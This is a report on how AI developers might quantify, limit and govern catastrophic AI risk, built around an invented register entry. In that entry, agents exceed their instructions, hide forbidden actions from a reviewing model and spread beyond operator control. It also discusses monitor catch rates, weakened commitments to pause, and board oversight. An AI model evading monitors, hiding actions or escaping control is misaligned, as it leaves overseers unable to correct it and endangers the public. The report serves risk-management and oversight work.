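Counting harm to people outside the company errs the other way. If the developer valued each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. A one-in-a-billion chance of this each year would then have an expected cost of $80 million a year, more than the exposure from either data leak.

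An expected loss is an average, which makes sense for leaks because a company can expect several over the years and set money aside for them. Extinction happens once or not at all, so no reserve can cover it.

It is better to leave the money field empty for extinction and record only the probability. Managers can compare that probability with a limit, and compare safety measures by how much each reduces it per dollar. They can still measure less severe outcomes of the same event in money and deaths. The estimate of extinction's probability matters more under this approach, because there is no monetary loss to multiply it by.

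### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers assess nuclear plants and spacecraft with probabilistic risk assessment, breaking an accident into steps and estimating the chance of each. They often know how frequently individual parts fail. Neural networks don't divide into parts with known failure rates, and they can fail in ways nobody has seen before. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running, and therefore asks assessors for orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities.

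Their procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Assessors describe the system, the period that the estimates cover and the assumptions behind them, such as that the system has no direct internet access.
2. They go through what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from things the system does too well as well as harm from its mistakes.
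3. They write scenarios that trace the steps from the system to the harm.
4. They give each outcome a severity level from 1 (at least one death or $10 million of damage) to 6 (at least 500 million deaths).
5. They estimate the chance of each step, given the steps before it, and combine these into a likelihood level from 0 to 8.
6. They look up the two levels in a table to find a risk level from 0 to 9. If a team's estimates differ widely, its members compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that still seems justified.

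The developer might have arrived at its 0.1% like this:

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| An agent seriously exceeds its instructions during the year | 20% |
| The reviewing model misses it | 8% |
| The agent spreads to outside computers before staff can stop it | 25% |
| The damage reaches $1 trillion | 25% |
| All four | 0.1% |

Only the 8% comes from a test, the planted-action test in entry 31. If an agent tried to hide its actions and the reviewing model missed 80% of them, the total would rise to 1%. Breaking the scenario into steps shows which guess matters most, though the estimate still depends on guesswork.

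The procedure correctly ranks the invented catastrophe, with a risk level of 6, above the invented small leak, with a 4. It can also rate extinction risks, because the severity scale includes deaths. An extinction scenario with a 0.1% chance gets an 8, and one with a chance of one in 100 million still gets a 6.

However, the final table is itself a risk matrix and has some of the faults that Cox described. Severity level 4 covers damage from $40 billion to $35 trillion, a range of almost 900-fold. The likelihood scale also has no level for chances between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

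Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are poor at telling small probabilities apart, that two teams may not reach the same result, and that nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time, expertise and access to the system. They add that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results, which is a worry if the developer's own staff make the estimates.

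The method is probably most reliable for risks that resemble familiar ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related approach that takes what attackers achieve without AI as a baseline and uses AI test scores to estimate how much the technology adds. Researchers have applied it to nine types of cyber risk, but no such baseline exists for loss of control.

### Asking experts

Where incident records are missing, companies and researchers can ask experts for estimates. Saeri and colleagues point out that past incidents are also a poor guide to future harm because AI systems change so quickly.

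In the MIT-led Delphi study mentioned earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts judged how likely and how severe AI risks were, as well as who was responsible for them. In a Delphi study, experts answer over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

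For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. After the first round in September 2025, the experts saw the spread of answers and each other's anonymous reasons. They could revise their estimates in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

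The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, meaning that companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks. They also considered a world with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are the five risks they judged most severe overall:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
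|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals measure uncertainty in the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. They disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without a track record.

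The percentages may well be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated the subjects they worked on. In earlier research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Estimates from forecasting tournaments are only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far worse event, such as the deaths of 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten.

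The definition of "catastrophic" also makes the results hard to interpret. A loss of $100 billion and 1 million deaths both reach the threshold, which equates one death with $100,000. The lower levels of Wisakanto's scale equate one death with $10 million. An expert thinking about money would therefore reach "catastrophic" at a much less serious event than one thinking about lives, and we can't tell from the percentages which the experts had in mind. The percentages aren't probabilities of extinction, and the 24 figures can't be added together because one event could count under several risks.

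A company can't copy the percentages into its register either, because they cover AI worldwide. The risk closest to entry 31 is AI misalignment, to which the experts gave a probability of about 17% over five years under business as usual, or roughly 3.7% a year. If the developer attributed a twentieth of this to its own agents, it would get about 0.18% a year, close to its own estimate. But the twentieth is invented, and the study offers no basis for choosing a better fraction.

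The method may be more useful to the developer than the numbers. The developer could ask a dozen specialists, including outsiders who don't depend on it for their income, to estimate each of the four steps in its own scenario, and record their reasons along with their estimates. Those estimates would at least be about the developer's own agents.

### Costing a fixed scenario

A third approach is to estimate what a particular event would cost without estimating its probability. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government do this for AI, on the model of its terrorism insurance programme. Congress set up the programme after the attacks of September 2001, when insurers had too little history to price terrorism risk. The government now pays most of the losses above a certain level.

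Each year the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack:

1. Treasury officials write a detailed scenario. In the 2026 one, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The officials specify the coordinates, the types of building affected and how soon the cloud service returns (within a week).
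2. Insurers estimate their total losses, including property damage and disability claims. All but the smallest have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do.
3. They work out how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay.
4. An outside firm combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without the insurers' names.

In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

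The developer could do something similar on a small scale. It might specify a scenario in which its agents disable payment systems in 12 countries for two weeks, then ask economists and insurers to estimate the damage, including missed wages, empty shops and hospitals that can't buy supplies. Their estimate would be a firmer basis for the severity field than a round figure like $1 trillion.

The exercise also makes people think about events outside their experience. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle in this field is that analysts haven't imagined many of the possible catastrophes, so they can't assign probabilities to them. It attributes this to the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones, and recommends generating and refining scenarios systematically.

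A cost estimate without a probability can't be used to rank one risk against another, and a single scenario covers only one of many possible catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI catastrophes could be global and set off further catastrophes, so a programme for AI might have to be much larger than the one for terrorism. They argue, however, that the damage would often be of a kind that insurers already estimate, such as damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This argument is convincing for a two-week payment failure, but insurers have no experience of estimating losses from a catastrophe that would destroy the insurance industry itself.

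They also expect underwriting discipline to restrain exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. It isn't clear how it would do this, since the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened. Insurers could estimate the losses and show that a frightening event would do less damage than people thought, but someone else would have to judge whether it was likely.

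### False precision, and the cost of leaving the field blank

All these methods can produce a number that looks more reliable than it is. A director who sees 50% beside the data leak and 0.1% beside the catastrophe may not realise that the first figure is based on years of incidents and the second mostly on guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when managers use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate money.

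Numbers this uncertain are also easy to manipulate. The developer's acceptance threshold is an expected company loss of $20 million a year. A 0.1% chance of the catastrophe gives an expected loss of $50 million, which is above the threshold, but a 0.03% chance gives $15 million, which is below it. A manager who wanted to avoid further safety measures could choose 0.03%, and nobody could prove it wrong.

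But a company that refuses to estimate still has to decide how much to spend on each risk. If an entry's likelihood field is blank, it has no exposure and will probably lose out to entries that have one, as if its likelihood were zero. Whenever the company gives an agent new access, it has also implicitly judged the danger small enough to proceed. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a rough estimate with written reasons is a better basis for decisions than calling a catastrophe "plausible", because other people can examine and dispute the reasons.

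The reply is persuasive as long as the company records how little it knows. The developer could add these fields to entry 31:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Chance of $1 trillion of outside harm | 0.01% to 1% a year; working figure 0.1% |
| Basis | Four estimated steps, of which one comes from a test |
| Expected outside harm | $100 million to $10 billion a year |
| Expected company loss | $5 million to $500 million a year |
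| Chance of extinction | 0.0001% to 0.01% a year, from six assessors; no money figure |
| What would change the estimate | A test of the reviewing model on an agent that hides its actions |

A range is harder to manipulate than a single figure, because a manager who wants to use the low end has to explain why the high end is wrong. The last field also gives the risk owner a task. The developer will have a reason to lower the top of its range if the reviewing model catches most of the hidden actions, but the working figure of 0.1% is probably too low if the model misses most of them.

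## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

In entry 31, the hypothetical developer estimates a 0.1% chance each year that its own AI agents do $1 trillion of harm to other people. Its directors must decide whether that risk is acceptable. Their threshold for accepting any single entry is an expected company loss of $20 million a year. That is little help here because it counts only the company's money, so they need a separate threshold for harm to others.

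### From a general aim to a limit

Campos and colleagues propose that developers replace typical aims such as "keep catastrophic risk low", which no test result could contradict, with a risk tolerance, their term for an acceptance threshold that covers harm to society. They prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. If nobody can quantify the severity, the company can describe a scenario in words and set a limit on its probability.

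Regulators in older industries have set limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour, or about one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

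If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so the developer can compare its extinction estimates with the British figures. Its six assessors put the chance of extinction between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The lowest estimate matches the limit below which Britain would broadly accept the risk from one plant, and the highest matches the limit above which it would forbid that risk. The comparison probably makes the developer's risk look more acceptable than it is, because the British limits protect individuals, and most people would think one event that killed everyone far worse than the same risk spread over unconnected accidents.

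For lesser catastrophes, Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that a company can divide among its activities. Suppose the developer's board allows a 0.1% chance per year that the company's activities together cause $1 trillion of outside harm. It allocates half, 0.05%, to the agents that staff use and keeps the rest for misuse by customers and other causes. These figures are invented, like all the developer's figures below. Under this split, Entry 31 uses twice its share.

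A budget also prevents a company from accepting many risks that are each tolerable alone but not together. Ten unrelated risks that each fall just within a 0.1% limit add up to about 1%. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers tend to accept or reject each risk separately in their safety frameworks, and often leave out how to judge the total.

### One pair of indicators, worked through

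Because engineers can't measure a 0.05% chance per year, Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators. When a key risk indicator reaches a set level, a key control indicator must reach a set level too. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks, the developer must protect the model from theft to a specified security level, which keeps the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

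Entry 31 already lists one indicator of each kind: the number of forbidden actions agents attempt each week, and the share of planted forbidden actions the reviewing model catches. The four-step estimate that produced the developer's 0.1% figure links the two.

The rows of this table differ only in the chance of a serious overstep and the chance that the control misses it. The chances that the agent then spreads and that the damage reaches $1 trillion stay at 25% each. Each row gives the weakest control that keeps the product of all four chances at 0.05%.

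| Forbidden actions attempted in a week | Chance of a serious overstep in a year | Highest tolerable miss rate | Planted actions the reviewing model must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 10% | 8% | 92% |
| 11 to 40 | 20% | 4% | 96% |
| 41 to 100 | 40% | 2% | 98% |

The agents currently attempt about 25 forbidden actions a week. At that rate, the reviewing model has to catch at least 96% of the planted ones. It caught 46 of 50, or 92%, so the developer has not met the requirement.

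Campos and colleagues would then pause development until the controls are good enough. The developer would not give agents new access or start using a more capable model internally. Staff could improve the reviewing model. They could also build a faster way to shut an agent down, cutting the chance that it spreads from 25% to 12.5%. The total would then be 0.05% even with the present reviewing model, and the board could approve a new pair.

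The developer's test also has too few planted actions to show that the reviewing model meets the threshold. If the model caught all 50, staff could be 95% confident that its true catch rate was above about 94%, but they would need 74 catches in a row to be equally confident that it was above 96%. The risk indicator has a worse flaw, because it counts only the attempts that somebody notices. If agents became better at hiding, the count would fall and the table would permit a weaker control. A safer rule would be to investigate any unexplained fall.

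Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. They still recommend setting the pairs before the final training run. Some protections take a long time to build, and managers with a finished model and a release date have a reason to choose lenient numbers.

### Limits on harm and limits on ability

The developer could write its rule for agents in either of two ways:

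- *As a limit on harm:* the chance that agents do $1 trillion of outside harm stays below 0.05% a year.
- *As a limit on ability:* if an agent can take over ten well-defended test computers without help, staff may run it only on an isolated network.

Staff could check the second rule in a few days. But the rule would stay the same if the company went from 100 agents to 100,000, or if every hospital switched to software that the agents could break into, even though either change would increase the risk.

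Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, call the first kind a risk threshold and the second a capability threshold. They consider risk thresholds more principled. A company that sets its limit in advance finds it harder to decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable all along. It can also spend its safety budget consistently, because it measures different dangers on the same scale. And it avoids committing too early to a safety measure that may turn out to be wrong.

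The main argument against risk thresholds is that they depend on estimates as unreliable and easy to manipulate as the developer's 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved. They would use computing power only to pick out models for closer examination, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

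The developer's pair follows this advice, since the 0.05% limit determines the numbers but staff act on the test results. A company that skips the first step has no stated reason for setting its capability threshold where it does. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar criticism of current practice. They add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, because capability tests may not reveal them.

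### How three frontier developers state their thresholds

The 16 companies that made the Seoul pledge in 2024 could base their thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of its risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied mainly on abilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

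| Threshold | In short | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as today's |
| New chemical or biological weapons | AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection |
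| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| Automated research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or probably accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Log critical development work and search the logs with AI; pursue ambitious security research; publish reports that outsiders review |

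Progress doubles in pace when two years' worth happens in one. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in that year to count as a doubling. Anthropic lists a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry beside each plan. For the last threshold, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even their own chief executives couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

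The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

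Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines critical capability levels. At these levels, a model could cause severe harm without further protection, in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. The company tests for early warning signs so that it can prepare before a model reaches one.

None of the three policies sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. They describe which abilities worry each company, but not how much risk it would accept once its safeguards are in place. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers also often omit a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model's abilities or safeguards that attackers get around.

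### How the promises to pause changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was well below the thresholds or had the required safeguards, though the company could use interim measures if the safeguards were late.

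The revision of 24 February 2026 dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry recommendations. Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
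- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That is the most likely situation in a race, and the one in which outsiders would most want a company to stop. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remained free to do so, but this doesn't give outsiders a commitment they can hold it to.

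Anthropic's main reason for the revision is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions. The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

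Other companies have added similar conditions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

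Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026 the reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or eliminating commitments to pause. They thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The criticism fairly describes the change, because a promise that binds a company only when its rivals behave well is weaker than one that always binds it. Whether the companies were wrong to make the change depends on what one company could achieve by pausing alone.

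Anthropic also changed the automated-research threshold in April and again in July. Since July the threshold has excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady or slows. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That may well be true, but a company that redefines a limit while approaching it will attract suspicion.

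Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the new policy's threshold, citing expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, compared with the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

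Under the 2023 promise, crossing a threshold without adequate protections would have required a pause. In its November filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications". Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company then paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

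This is good evidence that a company might stop without a binding promise. But a company that pauses general release can still use its new models internally, where Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to arise first, according to its policy.

### Whether one company's limit lowers the total risk

Suppose the invented developer adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and two less careful rivals add 0.3% each, for a total of about 0.7%. If the developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.6%. But its customers and engineers may move to the rivals, which then have more money and less reason to be careful. If each rival's risk rises to 0.35%, the total returns to 0.7%, and any larger increase makes it higher than before the pause.

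The argument for carrying on therefore depends on how strongly rivals respond, and the companies that make it haven't published an estimate of that response. Every developer can also make the same argument. The two rivals could each cite the other as a reason to carry on, and all three companies would then continue even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a further reason against stopping. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the industry must slow down, and he proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He argues that when a careful company's safety practices attract recruits and customers, rivals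 have a reason to copy them. If he is right, a lone pause might lower the rivals' risk instead of raising it, which would strengthen the case for pausing.

Comparing a new model with rivals' models can also let risk build up over time. Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline such as the models already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this baseline can keep moving. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, then after ten such increases a model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the first, even if every company followed its rule. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. A developer could go further and keep a fixed limit alongside the comparison, so that its board would at least know when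 the industry as a whole had passed that limit.

A developer should still take measures that require little time. For example, the hypothetical developer can test its reviewing model on 74 planted actions whatever its rivals do.

### Who may accept a risk for other people

When the developer accepts a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, its owners receive the profit, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on such risks. Campos and colleagues agree, and think regulators should set them through a democratic process.

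Risk estimates can't settle how to weigh possible harms against benefits such as new medicines, how much it is reasonable to spend on avoiding a harm, or how cautious to be when harms and benefits are uncertain. Someone has to make those judgements. Koessler and colleagues point out that limits based on total harm and benefit can leave out fairness, though regulators can correct for this. For instance, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

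Consent is another possible basis for accepting a risk, as when a patient agrees to a dangerous operation. But 8 billion people can't each agree to a training run, and most of them can't vote in the country where it happens. If the risk crosses borders, even a democratic regulator could therefore consent on behalf of only some of the people exposed to it.

Until regulators act, a company can realistically choose only whether to publish its risk limit or keep it private. Campos and colleagues want developers to state the limit, consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. The developer could publish its 0.05% figure with the reasoning behind it, and invite objections from people who don't work for it or own its shares. Publishing wouldn't give the company a right to impose the risk, but it would let regulators and the public argue about a specific number.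 At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final judgement, and the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on marginal risk.

### What the law supplies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk for frontier developers as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

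New York's legislature originally passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act uses the broader idea of systemic risk, which includes large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Koessler and colleagues note that the Act classifies models as posing such risk if their training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Ziosi and colleagues explain that, under the Code, developers set their own criteria for accepting a risk but must include a safety margin. The Code also requires them to give reasons for releasing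 a model. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later.

| Document | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society; no figure |
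| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems; no figure |

A company that copies the term "catastrophic risk" into its risk register should record which definition it means. Anthropic acknowledges that its own definition differs from the legal ones, which it addresses in separate compliance documents.

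The laws specify the size of the harm more precisely than its acceptable probability. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. This is partly because legislators built on what companies were already doing. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three laws, and those frameworks never contained a probability either.

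Entry 31 clearly falls under the Californian definition, since its outside harm starts at 1,000 deaths or $10 billion and the agent evades its operators' control. The developer would have to explain publicly how it assesses and reduces such risks. It could set its limit at 0.05% a year, or ten times as high, and still comply with the law.

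## Owners, budgets and business plans

Entry 31 puts the invented developer's chance of catastrophe at 0.1% a year, twice the board's limit of 0.05%. To close the gap, the company has to take engineers and computing power away from other work, and perhaps delay a product. Somebody needs the authority and the money to do that, and a pay packet that doesn't shrink as a result. (All the developer's staff, rules and figures below are invented.)

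### The owner and the people who check the owner

Campos and colleagues recommend that a senior manager own each risk and make the decisions that raise or lower it. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges those decisions but owns no risks, which avoids a conflict of interest. Internal auditors test whether the process works and report to a board committee rather than the managers they check.

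Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, sorts similar roles into a model that is standard in banking. Managers who build the products form the first line, risk and legal staff who support and challenge them form the second, and internal audit forms the third. The developer fills the roles for entry 31 like this:

| Role | Person | Work on entry 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner (first line) | Daniel Osei, head of research computing | Decides what agents can reach; carries out the action plan |
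| Chief risk officer (second line) | Lucia Ferrer | Questions Osei's estimates; keeps the register; can send a decision to the board committee |
| Head of internal audit (third line) | Tom Hale | Repeats the planted-action test without warning |
| Board risk committee | Three outside directors | Oversees the 0.05% limit; meets Hale without other managers present |

Outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so Schuett thinks they need an independent ally inside the company. For example, Hale might discover that Osei's team had tuned the reviewing model on the same planted actions it later used as a test, a fact Osei would have little reason to volunteer.

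The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In 2015, 75% of internal auditors surveyed across 166 countries said their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence comes from 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It suggests that managers of audited units perceive a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but those perceptions may be wrong. Critics also say that risk staff often work too closely with the managers responsible for making profits and see only what those managers choose to show them. Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but thinks the results depend mostly on how a company sets the model up.

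Some entries have no natural owner. Schuett warns that nobody may be responsible for a diffuse risk, or that two teams may each assume the other is handling it. The developer found two such cases when it checked its register against the 24 risk types. One was collusion between AI agents, since Osei runs the agents that staff use and the head of products runs the ones that customers use. The company gives the whole entry to Osei because splitting it would dilute the responsibility.

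The other was the risk that an insider uses the most capable model to gain power over others. The chair of the board's risk committee has to own this risk because the chief executive, the obvious owner, is one of the insiders it covers. Hale's team checks who has used the model and for what.

Naming a risk owner also achieves little if that person has no authority. xAI's framework provides for risk owners, but the Future of Life Institute found that it doesn't define who makes deployment decisions or how.

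### Who can stop a release

Authority matters most when a product is finished and customers are waiting for it. Campos and colleagues want companies to agree in advance on go/no-go rules and on a fast way to reach senior managers if a risk suddenly changes.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises leadership on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse leadership's decision. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised leadership's power to override the group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power.

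Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework permits an external release only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't identify that function, though an earlier version named some councils that could approve the company's response plans. The reviewers complained of "a lack of clear decision-making authority", and the institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives.

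Both companies answered the institute's survey before the reviewers graded them, so those answers don't respond to the findings. OpenAI's framework supports a partial defence. Campos and colleagues argue that advisers and decision-makers should be separate people. By that standard, an advisory group shouldn't be able to block releases, because it would then be making decisions as well as advising. The important safeguard is someone independent who can overrule the leadership, and OpenAI's board committee can do that if it hears about a dispute before the release. Google DeepMind's framework supports no comparable defence because it doesn't name anyone.

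The invented developer tries to keep the roles separate and still make it possible to stop a release. Ferrer can't forbid one, but can refer it to the board committee, and the release waits until the committee answers. The company also sets three gates:

| Before | The company must show that |
|---|---|
| The final training run | The budget covers the controls the new model will probably need |
| Staff use the model | The reviewing model catches 74 planted actions out of 74, and staff can shut down every agent within five minutes |
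| Customers use the model | Staff have finished the misuse tests and completed the minimum testing period |

### From the register to the budget

Campos and colleagues include an action plan in each register entry, with deadlines, responsibilities and resources. The EU's Code of Practice similarly expects companies to give the people responsible for systemic risks enough staff, money and computing power. Osei has two measures to choose from:

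| Measure | Resources | Cost a year | Chance of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster shutdown | 12 engineers | $6 million | 0.05% |
| Stronger reviewing model | 8 researchers and 2% of the company's computing power | $44 million | 0.05% |
| Both | All of the above | $50 million | 0.025% |

The faster shutdown is an easy choice because it meets the board's limit, costs $6 million and cuts the company's expected losses by $25 million a year. Adding the stronger reviewing model costs $44 million and cuts those losses by only another $12.5 million, so a finance director who counted only company losses would reject it. But it also reduces expected outside harm by another $250 million a year. With both measures in place, the developer would still meet the limit even if one of the four guesses behind the estimate were wrong by a factor of two.

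Safety measures therefore need a budget line that doesn't compete with other projects on financial return. The board can treat its risk limit as a fixed requirement, like a fire code, and ask managers for the cheapest reliable way to meet it with a safety margin.

Developers also have to budget for controls early. Campos and colleagues propose that developers use scaling laws, which predict how a model's abilities grow with computing power, to anticipate which controls the model will need. The invented developer approves the controls and the training run in the same vote, so it cannot fund the run and leave the controls for next year.

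The business plan affects entry 31 more than any safety measure does. The developer plans to run ten times as many agents by 2029. If each is as risky as today's, the chance of catastrophe will rise from 0.025% to 0.25% a year, five times the limit, even with both measures in place. The plan has to include either much better controls or fewer agents. This problem would not appear in a register that describes only today's company.

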